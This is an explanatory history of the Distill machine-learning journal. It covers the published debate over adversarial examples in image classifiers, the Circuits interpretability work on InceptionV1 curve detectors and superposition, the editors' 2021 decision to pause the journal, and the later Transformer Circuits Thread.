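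Preetum Nakkiran, of Harvard and OpenAI, accepted the experiment but thought it was only part of the explanation. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that the standard attack repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction makes the target class more likely. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so nudging a picture of a dog toward "plane" may make it bluer. A network that learns from such pictures that blue means "plane" will recognize some real planes.

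He designed an attack to avoid this. He trained ten more networks on the same task and made each nudge reduce the sum

(attacked network's error for "plane") + (ten other networks' average error for "dog")

The altered image therefore had to fool one network while the other ten still recognized the dog. Making the picture more plane-like in any general way would have misled all eleven, so the attack had to exploit peculiarities of its target. Nakkiran tried it with a limit on how much each pixel could change and with a limit on the total change:

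| Attack | Fooled the target network | Fooled a newly trained network | Accuracy on real photographs after training on the relabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, limit on total | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His images fooled their target almost every time and other networks almost never. When he repeated the relabeling experiment with the fixed rule, networks trained on his images did far worse than guessing on real photographs. They had learned the visible pattern, that dogs carry the label of another class, and applied it faithfully. These adversarial examples evidently contained nothing useful about real photographs. (His figures for the standard attack are lower than the 43.7 percent in the original paper, but he allowed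 larger changes to the images, so the results aren't directly comparable.)

Nakkiran also built a problem in which every sensible feature was robust. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and he gave a tenth of them the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can tolerate a change of 0.9 in every pixel, but a change of 0.01 could fool the network he trained. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, as it fit the wrong labels. In this case, the vulnerability came from overfitting and not from anything in the images.

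In *Discussion and Author Responses*, MIT researchers Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had never meant to rule out that adversarial examples could be bugs. They thanked Nakkiran for pointing out a natural misunderstanding, which their title had presumably encouraged. They kept the narrower claim that fixing the bugs won't make networks safe from attack, because useful non-robust features will remain. They also argued that Nakkiran's experiment supported their view, since other networks learned nothing from the images that didn't transfer to them.

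The experiments held up better in the discussion than the theory did. The MIT researchers did not answer another objection from Nakkiran, that their definition of a non-robust feature was "vacuous". He argued that for every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the real data, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. In reply to a different comment, the researchers acknowledged that their definition allows cases that their experiments rule out, and called a more precise definition an important direction for future work.

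### Checking for a simpler explanation

Gabriel Goh, who wrote the momentum article, suspected that the network might have learned ordinary visible features after all. In their reply, the MIT researchers explained how this could happen, using the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can move by only 0.1. With random labels, half the images labeled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero across them. After the attack it averages 0.1, and across the images labeled "dog" it averages −0.1. A network could use this small difference to recognize real cats. With the fixed rule, every image labeled "cat" is a dog, so the feature averages −0.9 even after the attack, and a network that relied on it would mistake real cats for dogs.

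In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a simple classifier that used only ten features he could prove were robust. After training on the randomly labeled images, it classified 23.5 percent of real photographs correctly, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing. After training on the fixed-rule images, it classified only 6.81 percent correctly. Robust features therefore explain some of the result for the randomly labeled images, and possibly more than Goh measured, since he tested only very simple ones. He found no sign that they explain the result for the fixed-rule images, and he thought this supported the MIT researchers' thesis.

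Goh compares his 23.5 percent with an accuracy of 88 percent, but the paper's figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3. The 88 seems to come from the ImageNet column of the same table. If so, the robust features alone reached more than a third of the network's accuracy rather than about a quarter. The reply doesn't mention the discrepancy, but it calls Goh's concern valid and explains that the fixed-rule version existed partly to deal with it.

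One disagreement was mainly about wording. Eric Wallace, of the Allen Institute for AI, showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as another network's mistakes, and suggested that the new network inherits what the old one had learned. The MIT researchers answered that this was their explanation too. Suppose the old network labels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs. A network trained on that mistake will learn the same association, which is often correct for real frogs.

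The other comments were more like extensions. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer wanted researchers to study many more kinds of failure than those caused by tiny changes to pixels. Reiichiro Nakano found that networks trained to resist attacks were better at repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. The MIT researchers ran new experiments to find out why.

### What the editors learned about reviewing

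The editors were struck by the commenters' effort. Some spent weeks on replications and new experiments, and some changed their minds about non-robust features, occasionally more than once. Goh and Nakkiran were both skeptical at first, but each independently rebuilt the relabeling experiment and got it to work. No commenter reported a failed replication. The replications were valuable because a researcher can easily overestimate a network's robustness by accidentally testing it with a weak attack.

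*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also went through normal conference review at NeurIPS, where one reviewer asked how the method avoided overfitting and whether the altered images looked more like their starting points or their targets. The reviewer left these sensible questions for the authors to answer, while Goh and Nakkiran ran experiments to answer their own. The final version of the paper cites both Goh and Nakkiran, including in a footnote clarifying that adversarial examples can have other causes.

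Distill's experiment suggests that researchers will review a paper very thoroughly if they find it interesting and can publish what they discover. It doesn't show that they would do so for an average submission. The paper was already famous, some of the commenters were working on it anyway, and the MIT researchers had released their code, networks and data. Two editors also had to coordinate 12 participants for one paper. The editors hoped to run more discussion articles, but Distill never published another.

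### Publishing an investigation in pieces

The Circuits thread examined whether the inside of a network contains anything a person can understand, a question the MIT paper had made more pressing. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk about the thread, Olah (2020) lists the MIT paper among the skeptical literature. The thread's contributors planned to go through InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, neuron by neuron. They considered its network of about 10,000 neurons small enough for a group of people to study.

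An explanation of one small family of neurons is too little for a normal paper. Distill's page for the thread therefore invited short articles on individual circuits and critical commentary from experts in neighboring fields. Contributors could add articles over time and talk to one another in a public Slack channel. The editors described the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. They said it might be great or terrible, and that they would try two threads before deciding.

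The thread opened in March 2020 with three claims, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, deliberately stated in a strong form:

- Features. The basic units of a neural network are features, such as curves or floppy ears, and people can understand them. A feature may be a single neuron or a particular combination of neurons.
- Circuits. The weights that connect features form *circuits*, which carry out computations that people can also understand.
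- Universality. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks have different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" cited as a precedent the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong.

The evidence for universality was the weakest, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks, including AlexNet, an influential 2012 design, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. If features differed from network to network, researchers would have to start again with each new network, and the case for spending years on InceptionV1 would be much weaker.

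In March 2021, Goh and several other contributors to the thread published a separate Distill article, "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks". It applied similar methods to CLIP, a newer network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. But they couldn't find neurons that explained everything CLIP could do. For example, it could often recognize a picture of San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron.

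### The evidence for curve detectors

The thread's most detailed work is about a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these neurons as a test case that might persuade skeptics. Almost everyone agreed that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears or faces. Curves are only a little more complicated than edges, and researchers can draw as many as they want.

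The first evidence came from feature visualization, the method of creating an image that strongly activates a neuron. It produced curves every time, even when the researchers set the program to generate different kinds of images. This rules out that the neurons respond to something that often appears alongside curves, such as clocks. But feature visualization shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron might behave quite differently when it is activated less strongly.

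Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand, without knowing how a curve-detecting neuron had responded to them. He labeled each as a curve at the neuron's preferred angle, an imperfect curve, a curve facing another way or something unrelated. His labels matched the neuron's responses well. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and the most negative values, before the activation function set them to zero, came from curves facing the wrong way.

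The researchers also drew their own curves and varied the radius, angle, color and brightness. The right curve could raise a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, while color and brightness made little difference. Corners activated the neurons less than curves did, but the activation increased as the researchers rounded the corners. They also rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As that neuron's response faded, the next neuron in the family began to respond.

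The evidence was weakest for ordinary photographs. The neuron was active at about 11 percent of positions, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to things Cammarata had not labeled as curves. The researchers weighted each response by its strength, so that one response of 500 counted as much as 50 responses of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's activity.

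Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remaining 45 percent to noisy images and labeling errors, because a closer look at what had activated the neuron often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He probably did miss some, since he had looked at so many curves that he was starting to see afterimages. But correcting the labels with the network's help is slightly circular, because using the neuron to find faint curves already assumes that it detects curves. A second person labeling the same images would have been a useful check.

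The drawings also showed that barely visible changes to a curve's angle or radius could alter a neuron's response by several standard deviations. A curve detector can thus be understandable but fragile, so understandable features aren't necessarily robust in the MIT researchers' sense.

### Building a curve from smaller ones

The weights provided the remaining evidence. The network first detects edges, then combines them into lines and small, crude curves, and then combines those into the ten curve detectors. Each curve detector receives input from a 5-by-5 grid of positions in the previous layer, so it has 25 weights for each type of earlier detector. When Olah and colleagues displayed these weights as a picture, the positive ones formed a curve.

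Suppose, using invented numbers, that the early detector for the same angle has a weight of 1 at five places along an arc and 0 everywhere else. A curve that follows the arc activates the early detector at all five places, adding 5 to the neuron's total. A straight line might activate it at one place, adding 1. The early detector for the opposite angle has weights of −1 at the same five places, so a curve bending the wrong way contributes −5 and the neuron stays inactive.

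The weights for the other nine neurons follow the same pattern, rotated to match each neuron's angle, so someone who understands one neuron mostly understands all ten. Later layers use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and rounded three-dimensional shapes.

The most demanding test was to write the circuit by hand. Olah wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, without copying any from InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested both the handmade circuit and the original on drawn curves. The handmade neurons responded in approximately the same way as the natural ones across a range of angles and radii, but handled different colors and textures less well.

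The handmade curve detectors are better evidence than a convincing diagram, because an explanation with a missing step wouldn't have produced working detectors. The original circuit has around 50,000 weights, and the researchers understood its method well enough to reproduce its main behavior. The handmade version shows that this method is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 does nothing else. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose purpose was unclear.

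Researchers can test whether a circuit matters to the final classification by changing the original network. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths, which suppress each other before a later layer combines them. In his talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, as expected from his account of the circuit.

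The researchers also used the methods to find a feature they had not thought of. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons probably help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The finding is mildly reassuring, because researchers who look for curves may read them into ambiguous evidence but are less likely to imagine something they weren't expecting.

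### Neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, a major challenge for the whole project. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections.

Olah and colleagues thought they knew why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. In a simplified case, three neurons each detect a different breed of dog, and a car activates all three moderately. A photograph of one dog strongly activates only one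 of them, so a later layer can still tell cars from dogs, provided that the two rarely appear together.

If features are often spread out like this, studying one neuron at a time will miss some of them, as it did with some curves. Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps in the angles their ten neurons covered, and thought that neurons responding to two different curves partly filled them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a newer method that searches for combinations of neurons, and found more curve detectors in the gaps. It also separated some of the neurons with several meanings into simpler features. These results support the original claim about features, which allowed for combinations of neurons, but count against the plan to understand the network neuron by neuron.

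As its title indicates, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers superposition as a third answer to the question of what adversarial examples are, which Distill's commenters had debated six years earlier.

### Is looking closely enough?

Olah and colleagues knew that many people considered interpretability too qualitative to be proper science. They replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. Scientists had neglected the microscope for about 50 years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one.

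The comparison with early cell biology shows that qualitative work can be important, but it doesn't help anyone decide which qualitative work to believe. The early study of cells also produced Schwann's mistaken theory. "Zoom In" made a better argument, that claims about circuits are *falsifiable* because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when someone changes its weights. The handmade curve detectors and the missing dog-head detector are tests of this kind. Many of the thread's shorter descriptions of neurons had much less evidence to support them.

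The researchers accepted that being rigorous limited each claim to a tiny part of the network. They had expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. If every group of ten neurons took one person three months, all 10,000 would take that person 250 years. But they said a glance at a neuron's synthetic image and the photographs that activate it is usually enough for a basic understanding. In mid-2020 Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the neurons quite well, including around 80 percent of those in the early layers.

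A basic understanding of most neurons may not be enough to understand the network. The unexplained part could be responsible for the behavior that somebody is worried about. Researchers could test this by rebuilding the network from only the parts they understand and measuring how much worse it performs. Work on the curve circuit was a first step toward this, on a very small scale.

### Who reviewed the thread

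The thread's articles did not go through Distill's usual review. Anyone could use the Slack channel to suggest an article, and the thread's existing authors decided whether to include it. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed. *Zoom In*, *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits* credit many people with detailed feedback but, unlike the GoogLeNet articles, don't name an acting editor or any formal reviewers.

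That feedback was sometimes substantial. In 2019, the neuroscientist Brian Wandell pressed the team about tuning curves, graphs of how a neuron's response changes with the stimulus, and about studying neurons in families. Both became central to the work on curves, and the researchers thought his advice made it much stronger. Brice Ménard, an astrophysicist, encouraged them to study the statistics of the neurons' activity. But advisers can't reject an article, and their objections aren't visible to readers.

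Distill was open about the thread's lighter review and asked readers to treat it as early, exploratory research. Invited criticism was supposed to make up for the lighter review. On the thread's page, Distill promises further comments from experts, but all nine entries there are articles, with no separate comments like Nakkiran's or Goh's. Readers therefore got much less public argument about the thread, which contained the editors' own research, than the discussion article gave them about a paper published elsewhere.

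Distill also tried the thread format on a subject outside interpretability, self-organizing systems. The thread grew out of "Growing Neural Cellular Automata" (2020), by Alexander Mordvintsev (who had co-written "Feature Visualization"), Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and the biologist Michael Levin. They trained a small network to control every cell in a grid. Each cell could sense only its neighbors, but together the cells grew into a picture, such as a lizard. A reader could erase part of the lizard with the mouse and watch it grow back. Three more articles followed by May 2021, about cells that recognize handwritten digits, cells that form textures, and ways to sabotage such systems. The same core group wrote all of them, so this thread, like Circuits, gave little evidence that the format would attract independent teams.

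### Did Distill create a research community?

The Circuits channel had more than 300 members by mid-2020 and over 600 by January 2021, though most of them only read. In his talk, Olah counted about 20 active participants and about ten researchers from several institutions working on circuits. Newcomers could ask for a small project to start with. Olah and Carter had complained in *Research Debt* that people who wanted to do this kind of work had nowhere to learn it, and the channel gave at least a few of them a place to learn.

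The format also let researchers publish results that would have been hard to place elsewhere. Cammarata and colleagues had worried that ten neurons were too narrow a topic for a paper. They began with a single article about curves and then planned three. Without the thread, they might have left out much of the detail that lets a skeptic examine the evidence. Later researchers used the thread, and the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series begun in December 2021, acknowledges that it builds heavily on the original.

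The Circuits research didn't depend on Distill. In 2018, two years before the thread opened, Olah began working out how weights build features, and he presented the main ideas in a 2019 keynote. *Zoom In* had six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI, which supported the project. Without a journal, they would still have had the time, computers and colleagues to continue, and they could still have opened a Slack channel.

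Outsiders also published very little in the thread. Its nine articles have nine authors, six of whom had written *Zoom In*, and Olah co-wrote every article. In 2020 he mentioned several unpublished drafts about circuits, and *Zoom In* mentioned future articles by Stefan Sietzen, an active member of the channel, but none by him appeared in the thread. The drafts may have failed for ordinary reasons or been published elsewhere. Contributors also faced the standard set by *Curve Detectors*, which took a paid team months to meet.

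The team would almost certainly have studied InceptionV1 without Distill. It probably would have published less detail, and fewer people outside OpenAI would have learned the methods by watching the work in progress. Distill therefore mainly helped spread the research, which may have mattered a great deal to the roughly ten researchers working on circuits in 2020.

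## The decision to stop in July 2021

On 2 July 2021 Distill's editors announced that the journal would pause for a year and might not come back. They would finish reviewing the papers they already had and let the two threads continue adding articles, but they would not accept new submissions. Chris Olah drafted the announcement with Nick Cammarata of the Circuits thread, Janelle Tam, and Sam Greydanus, who had published in the journal in 2019. They thanked people who had helped them as they struggled with the decision "over the last few years".

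The editors claimed that a journal was the wrong tool for encouraging explanatory research and that running one had exhausted them. Either claim could be true without the other. They knew about their exhaustion at first hand but had much less evidence about how the journal had affected other people's careers.

### Why the editors gave up their theory

The founders had intended Distill to turn unusual web articles into publications that universities recognized. This plan relied on hiring and promotion committees taking an article more seriously because Distill had published it. By 2021 the editors doubted that committees did so, and that any extra credit was enough to persuade more researchers to write such articles.

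The editors now thought that open-minded institutions would credit a good article wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones were unmoved by Distill. Olah explained this more fully in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) released on 11 August. He talks about Distill as if it were still running, so they probably recorded the interview before the announcement. He said a traditional institution would decide Distill was too weird. A journal could make a difference only to the institutions between the open-minded and the traditional, and he had come to think there were few of them.

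Olah and the essay offer only the editors' impressions as evidence for this. They don't cite a survey of committees or describe what happened to any author who applied for a job with a Distill article. The editors had worked with many authors, so their impressions carry some weight. But Olah and Carter had spent the journal's whole life in industrial laboratories and wouldn't necessarily have heard when a university department counted a Distill article in somebody's favor. Four years was also a short trial. A new professor in the United States usually waits about six years for a tenure decision, so few professors hired when Distill launched could have come up for tenure before it stopped.

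Olah's life suggests that outside approval can matter a great deal. He left university without a degree and won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects. The adults around him had been unsupportive but became supportive once he had the award. He told 80,000 Hours that unusual work is much easier when a third party has validated it. Acceptance by a journal is a smaller validation of the same kind, though hiring committees may be harder to impress than families.

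The editors' doubts about the second step are more convincing. They believed the main obstacles were the effort an article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. Olah put the effort at five times that of a typical paper. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about publishing his article, Greydanus (2020) estimated that going from idea to final draft took twice as long as for a conference paper.

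If an ordinary paper takes 200 hours, a Distill article would take 400 hours by Greydanus's estimate and 1,000 by Olah's. A committee that gave both kinds of work equal credit would therefore be giving the Distill article half as much credit per hour by the first estimate and a fifth as much by the second. Even if the journal had made its articles fully respectable, an ambitious researcher would still have done better to write ordinary papers. Olah concluded that people wrote such articles because they badly wanted to, and that no realistic career reward would persuade many others to do so.

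Credit may still have mattered, because 1,000 hours is too much only in relation to the reward. Greydanus felt he often learned as much from one Distill article as from ten conference papers. If other readers had the same experience, authors were doing two to five times the work to give readers ten times the benefit, and received hardly any of that added benefit themselves. *Research Debt* had described the same problem in 2017, and the editors had found that the reward a journal could offer was too small to solve it.

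Olah used himself as an example of the shortage of skills. He said he wasn't an exceptional artist or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but for a while he was plausibly the best in the world at the combination, because society trains people for standard sets of skills. Topos Institute estimated that each Distill article had required a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. The journal didn't find many people who could fill all three roles. On its list of articles, Gabriel Goh, Awni Hannun, Andreas Madsen and Augustus Odena each appear as the only author of one, although Carter had redesigned many of Goh's diagrams.

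The editors still thought Distill had done a lot of good. In a partial copy of Distill's essay, the benefits they list are mentoring, encouragement and a community for authors, the template, and excellent articles by people involved in the journal. They argued that none of this came from Distill's being a journal, which seems too strong. Olah said in the interview that Distill had given its editors "a little bit of credibility" for experiments such as the 2019 discussion article, whose commenters received a citable publication for their work. Authors presumably also accepted so much mentoring partly because they hoped to be published.

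### Mentor, judge and author

Many of the editors' difficulties came from both mentoring authors and judging their articles, which would have been easier to do separately. In 2018 they admitted that editors found it hard to reject an article after spending dozens of hours helping its author. By 2021 they had also concluded that a journal was a poor way to allocate mentoring. Mentors help most when they work with a few people who share their interests and begin early in a project, but editors hear from everyone who submits, usually after the author has settled the article's basic structure. Many authors also didn't realize when they submitted how much work remained.

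Greydanus's experience shows that the arrangement could work well. He had to delete his draft and start again a couple of times, and the editors spent a lot of time teaching him the skills he needed. He found the process painful but thought it would make anyone a better researcher. Olah became his co-author, so the journal published another article co-written by one of its editors.

Critics had complained about editors publishing in Distill at least since Kent Anderson's article in 2018. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't expected running a journal to be so political, and that some people were upset because they thought it was corrupt for editors to publish in their own journal. The editors replied in the hiatus essay that their own articles were one of the good things about Distill. Few people cared enough about interactive articles to spend months on one, and many of those who did ran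 the journal or were friends with someone who did. Some had become editors only after publishing there. An editor at arm's length made each decision, and the editors suspected that for every critic there were many satisfied readers who never wrote in.

The editors described their own share of Distill's publications as "a non-trivial fraction", but it was about half before 2020. It remained about half afterward even though, according to the essay, they had held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

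This defense shows that the articles were worth publishing, which even critics might accept, but it doesn't show whether an outsider's article of the same quality would have been accepted as easily. Answering that would require seeing the rejected submissions, which are private. The essay argues more convincingly that the journal format can discourage good work. A researcher can put a superb article on her own website without anyone calling it corrupt, but the same article would look suspicious in a journal she edits, and she might decide not to publish it at all. The editors thought that a structure with this effect was probably a bad one.

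The editors blamed their burnout on two risk factors. The first was having conflicting goals, such as supporting authors and rejecting them, or writing beautiful articles and running an independent journal. The second was having goals that nobody could meet. In the early years, editors often spent 50 hours or more on someone else's article, about as much work as writing a short one themselves, and still felt they were falling short. They also struggled to decide how much they owed to people who submitted articles.

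Because several volunteers had burned out, not just one, the editors inferred that the journal's structure was partly responsible. The inference is reasonable but far from certain, since these volunteers also shared demanding research jobs and a perfectionism that had already helped to stall the Distill Prize. They might have burned out running any ambitious project in their spare time.

### The case for self-publication

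The editors recommended self-publication instead of a journal for most articles, either on a website made for the article or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv", a server that would accept web pages as arXiv accepts PDFs. Self-publication is fast, doesn't require an article to fit a journal's scope, and lets authors use any format they like. The editors thought journals would still have an important role in a few cases.

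Self-publishing was close to what Olah had done before Distill. In March 2017 he told readers of his blog, colah, that he didn't plan to write any more of his deep learning articles there, because he could serve the community better at Distill. One of his reasons was that co-authors got too little credit on somebody else's site. By July 2021 the editors had a simpler solution than a journal, since each article could have its own website that didn't belong to any one author. David Ha, who had helped write Distill's article on handwriting, had already published later work with collaborators this way, using the Distill template and free hosting from GitHub.

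The editors acknowledged that peer review can catch false or irreproducible results, save readers from papers that aren't worth their time, and give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere. It also makes rival groups answer each other's criticism, and it may be fairer when reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. But they doubted that journals were an efficient way to get these benefits. They thought that for every paper on a subject like COVID, where mistakes could hurt the public, there were thousands that only a handful of specialists would read, and that the reviewers came from that same handful. They would rather have reviewers concentrate on important or controversial papers. Their evidence was the discussion article, whose commenters had worked far harder than ordinary reviewers do.

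By this reasoning, however, Distill's own articles were among those most in need of review. The journal told prospective authors in its submission instructions that tens of thousands of people would read their work. An error in such an article misleads far more people than one in a paper for specialists. Reviewers had also caught some errors in Distill's articles, including two serious ones in Goh's article on momentum.

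The editors' most interesting argument for self-publication is that it lets the person with the most to gain, the author, organize the review. In a journal's review, the author has little control over the process, and the editor and reviewers have no particular reason to hurry. Much of the best feedback in science probably comes instead from colleagues whom the author asks for comments, and who can concentrate on helping someone they know.

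Informal review works best for people who know the right colleagues. Someone like Olah could send a draft to leading researchers and expect careful replies, but a student at a little-known university might get none. The editors said they wanted to find better ways to support junior researchers and promote fairness, but they didn't describe any. As with the Circuits thread, readers also never see the objections an author ignored.

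The editors pointed out that posting on arXiv had become the main way to publish in many areas of physics, and that machine learning researchers also posted a great deal there. But researchers in both fields often submit the same papers to a journal or conference, so arXiv's popularity doesn't show that they could do without formal review.

### Had the reforms of 2018 failed?

In August 2018 the editors stopped mentoring authors during review and made it easier to find outside editors when they had a conflict of interest. Two of the monthly issues listed in Distill's guide for librarians, August 2018 and July 2021, contained only a statement from the editors.

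| Year | Standalone articles | Thread articles | Months with an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2017 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2018 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 2020 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 2021 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 28 | 13 | 33 |

Distill published more often after the reforms, but most of the increase came from threads, which a small group of regular authors wrote. The journal published 12 articles in its first 28 months, up to the end of 2018, and 29 in the next 33 months, 13 of them in threads. Standalone articles came out about once every two months in both periods. They peaked in 2019, and some of that year's articles may have been in progress before the rules changed. Counting threads, 2020 was Distill's busiest year, so the journal was not in decline when it paused.

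Review times are harder to judge because neither Distill's 2018 update nor the hiatus essay reports how long reviews took. Distill's instructions allowed up to about four months in all but warned that the time could vary a lot. Greydanus advised authors to expect about twice as long as for a conference. In 2021 the editors wrote that reviews had become much slower than they had intended and more like those of a typical journal, and that they weren't sure the process was still worth the authors' time.

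Reducing the mentoring didn't solve the problem, because the editors still found that every article needed significant work from them. This was probably unavoidable unless they lowered their standards, since few people could write a finished Distill article without help, and the journal would have published almost nothing if the editors hadn't provided it. With less mentoring, review at Distill also lost much of what had distinguished it from review elsewhere. The reforms might have worked better if the editors had recruited a larger team early on, before they were exhausted. Instead, editors who were already over capacity in 2018 had to find, test and train any newcomers.

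The editors believed that Distill's bottleneck was a shortage of authors, but they never published a count of serious submissions, which would help to settle the question. If good drafts were waiting in a queue, the shortage was of editors instead. The editors did write that mentoring everyone who submitted was overwhelming, so there must have been more would-be authors than they could look after, but they didn't say how many had a promising article.

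### Other possible explanations

The pause also came shortly after Olah changed jobs. He had left OpenAI in December 2020 to help start Anthropic, a company that builds large AI models and studies their safety, and several of the people behind Distill went there too. The newsletter writer behind Dynamically Typed's *ML Research links* had hoped that the move wouldn't affect the journal, and when the pause came a month later, he jokingly wondered whether he had jinxed it. Starting a company presumably left Olah with less spare time, though any link to the pause is speculation. The new job can't be the only reason, because the editors had been considering the decision for years and Olah had earlier moved from Google to OpenAI without closing the journal.

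Hiring someone might have helped, but the hiatus essay doesn't discuss it. If the editors had spent 50 hours on each of the 41 articles, the total would be 2,050 hours, or about one year of full-time work spread over five years. At 80 hours each, it would be about a year and two thirds. Rejected submissions, peer review and the software added to the work, but the companies that had sponsored the launch could still have afforded it. The $125,000 set aside for the prize might have paid a good designer for most of the time spent on articles.

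Paying separate people as mentors would also have removed one of the conflicts, because a salaried designer could have helped an author for weeks without a say in whether the journal accepted the article. But it wouldn't have shortened the author's own work much or persuaded a conservative committee to value that work.

Some readers thought that full-time staff could have saved Distill, or could make a second attempt succeed. One wanted at least two editors with a shared vision and no other job, but warned that such people are hard to hire. They need research talent, taste and the ability to run an organization, and most researchers with all three would rather do research. Handing the work to junior staff would be slower than doing it oneself for the first six months or so. Another reader blamed Distill's standards, and argued that a decent paper with working code and a few ugly interactive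 diagrams would be better than a PDF.

At least one newer project plans to test whether paying reviewers helps. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are the managing editors of a planned journal about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, calls the usual committee of unpaid reviewers a flawed model. They have philanthropic funding, plan to try paying and naming reviewers, and intend to publish their turnaround times, which Distill never did. The comparison with Distill is only partial, because Distill most lacked people who could redesign an article, and paying reviewers wouldn't have provided them.

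### Why nobody took over

The editors considered handing Distill to someone else but decided against it. They felt protective of the journal's "quirkiness" and thought much of its value lay in showing an odd, personal idea of what scientific publishing could be. They would rather preserve it as it was than dilute it with weaker editing.

The editors also worried that a half-hearted Distill would do harm. People often mentioned the journal as a model for publishing in machine learning, but the editors no longer believed in that model and couldn't keep up the level of editing that made it attractive. They also worried that Distill's existence might be keeping others from starting something better. This worry is in some tension with the decision not to hand the journal over, because closing Distill left room for a successor but meant that it would have to build up readers and a reputation from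 nothing. As late as 2025, Topos Institute wrote that there was no successor.

Readers were mostly sorry and sympathetic. *Dynamically Typed* called Distill "my favorite machine learning journal" and regretted losing its polished articles, but accepted the editors' reasoning that the mentoring, the template and the authors had mattered more than the journal. Pollock (2025), who read the essay for its account of how hard such a project is to run, called Distill "amazing". Topos Institute drew nearly the opposite conclusion to the editors. It recommended grants and more academic credit for explanations, because academics are too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, and a journal that can't offer them credit will mainly attract people from outside universities. It also suggested that authors share reusable interactive diagrams, which would reduce the effort the editors had complained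 about.

Distill published two more articles in September 2021. Both introduced newcomers to graph neural networks, which work on data made of linked items, such as molecules or social networks. Explaining existing ideas was the kind of work the journal had set out to reward. None of the seven authors was among the three editors of 2018. The editors had left both threads open, but neither received any additions after the announcement.

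The year's pause ended in July 2022 without a new issue. Distill's front page now describes it as a journal that "operated 2016-2021" and is on an indefinite hiatus. The articles are still online and free to read.

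## Where this kind of work went, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021, five months after Distill stopped taking submissions, Olah's new team at Anthropic launched the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. It continues the research of Distill's Circuits thread. The team explained on the site that they would previously have submitted such work to Distill, but with the journal on hiatus, they were following the example of David Ha, who made a website for each project. Olah and Distill's other editors had also recommended self-publishing.

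### A laboratory's own publication

The site opened with five items in a week: a long paper, some exercises, a set of rough recorded talks, and notes on two pieces of software. One of the programs, PySvelte, connected Python, the language most machine learning researchers already used, to interactive diagrams on web pages. By 6 July 2026 the *Transformer Circuits Thread* had 54 items, not counting a link to the original thread on Distill:

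| Year | Updates | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (December) | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 5 |
| 2025 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026 (to 6 July) | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 35 |

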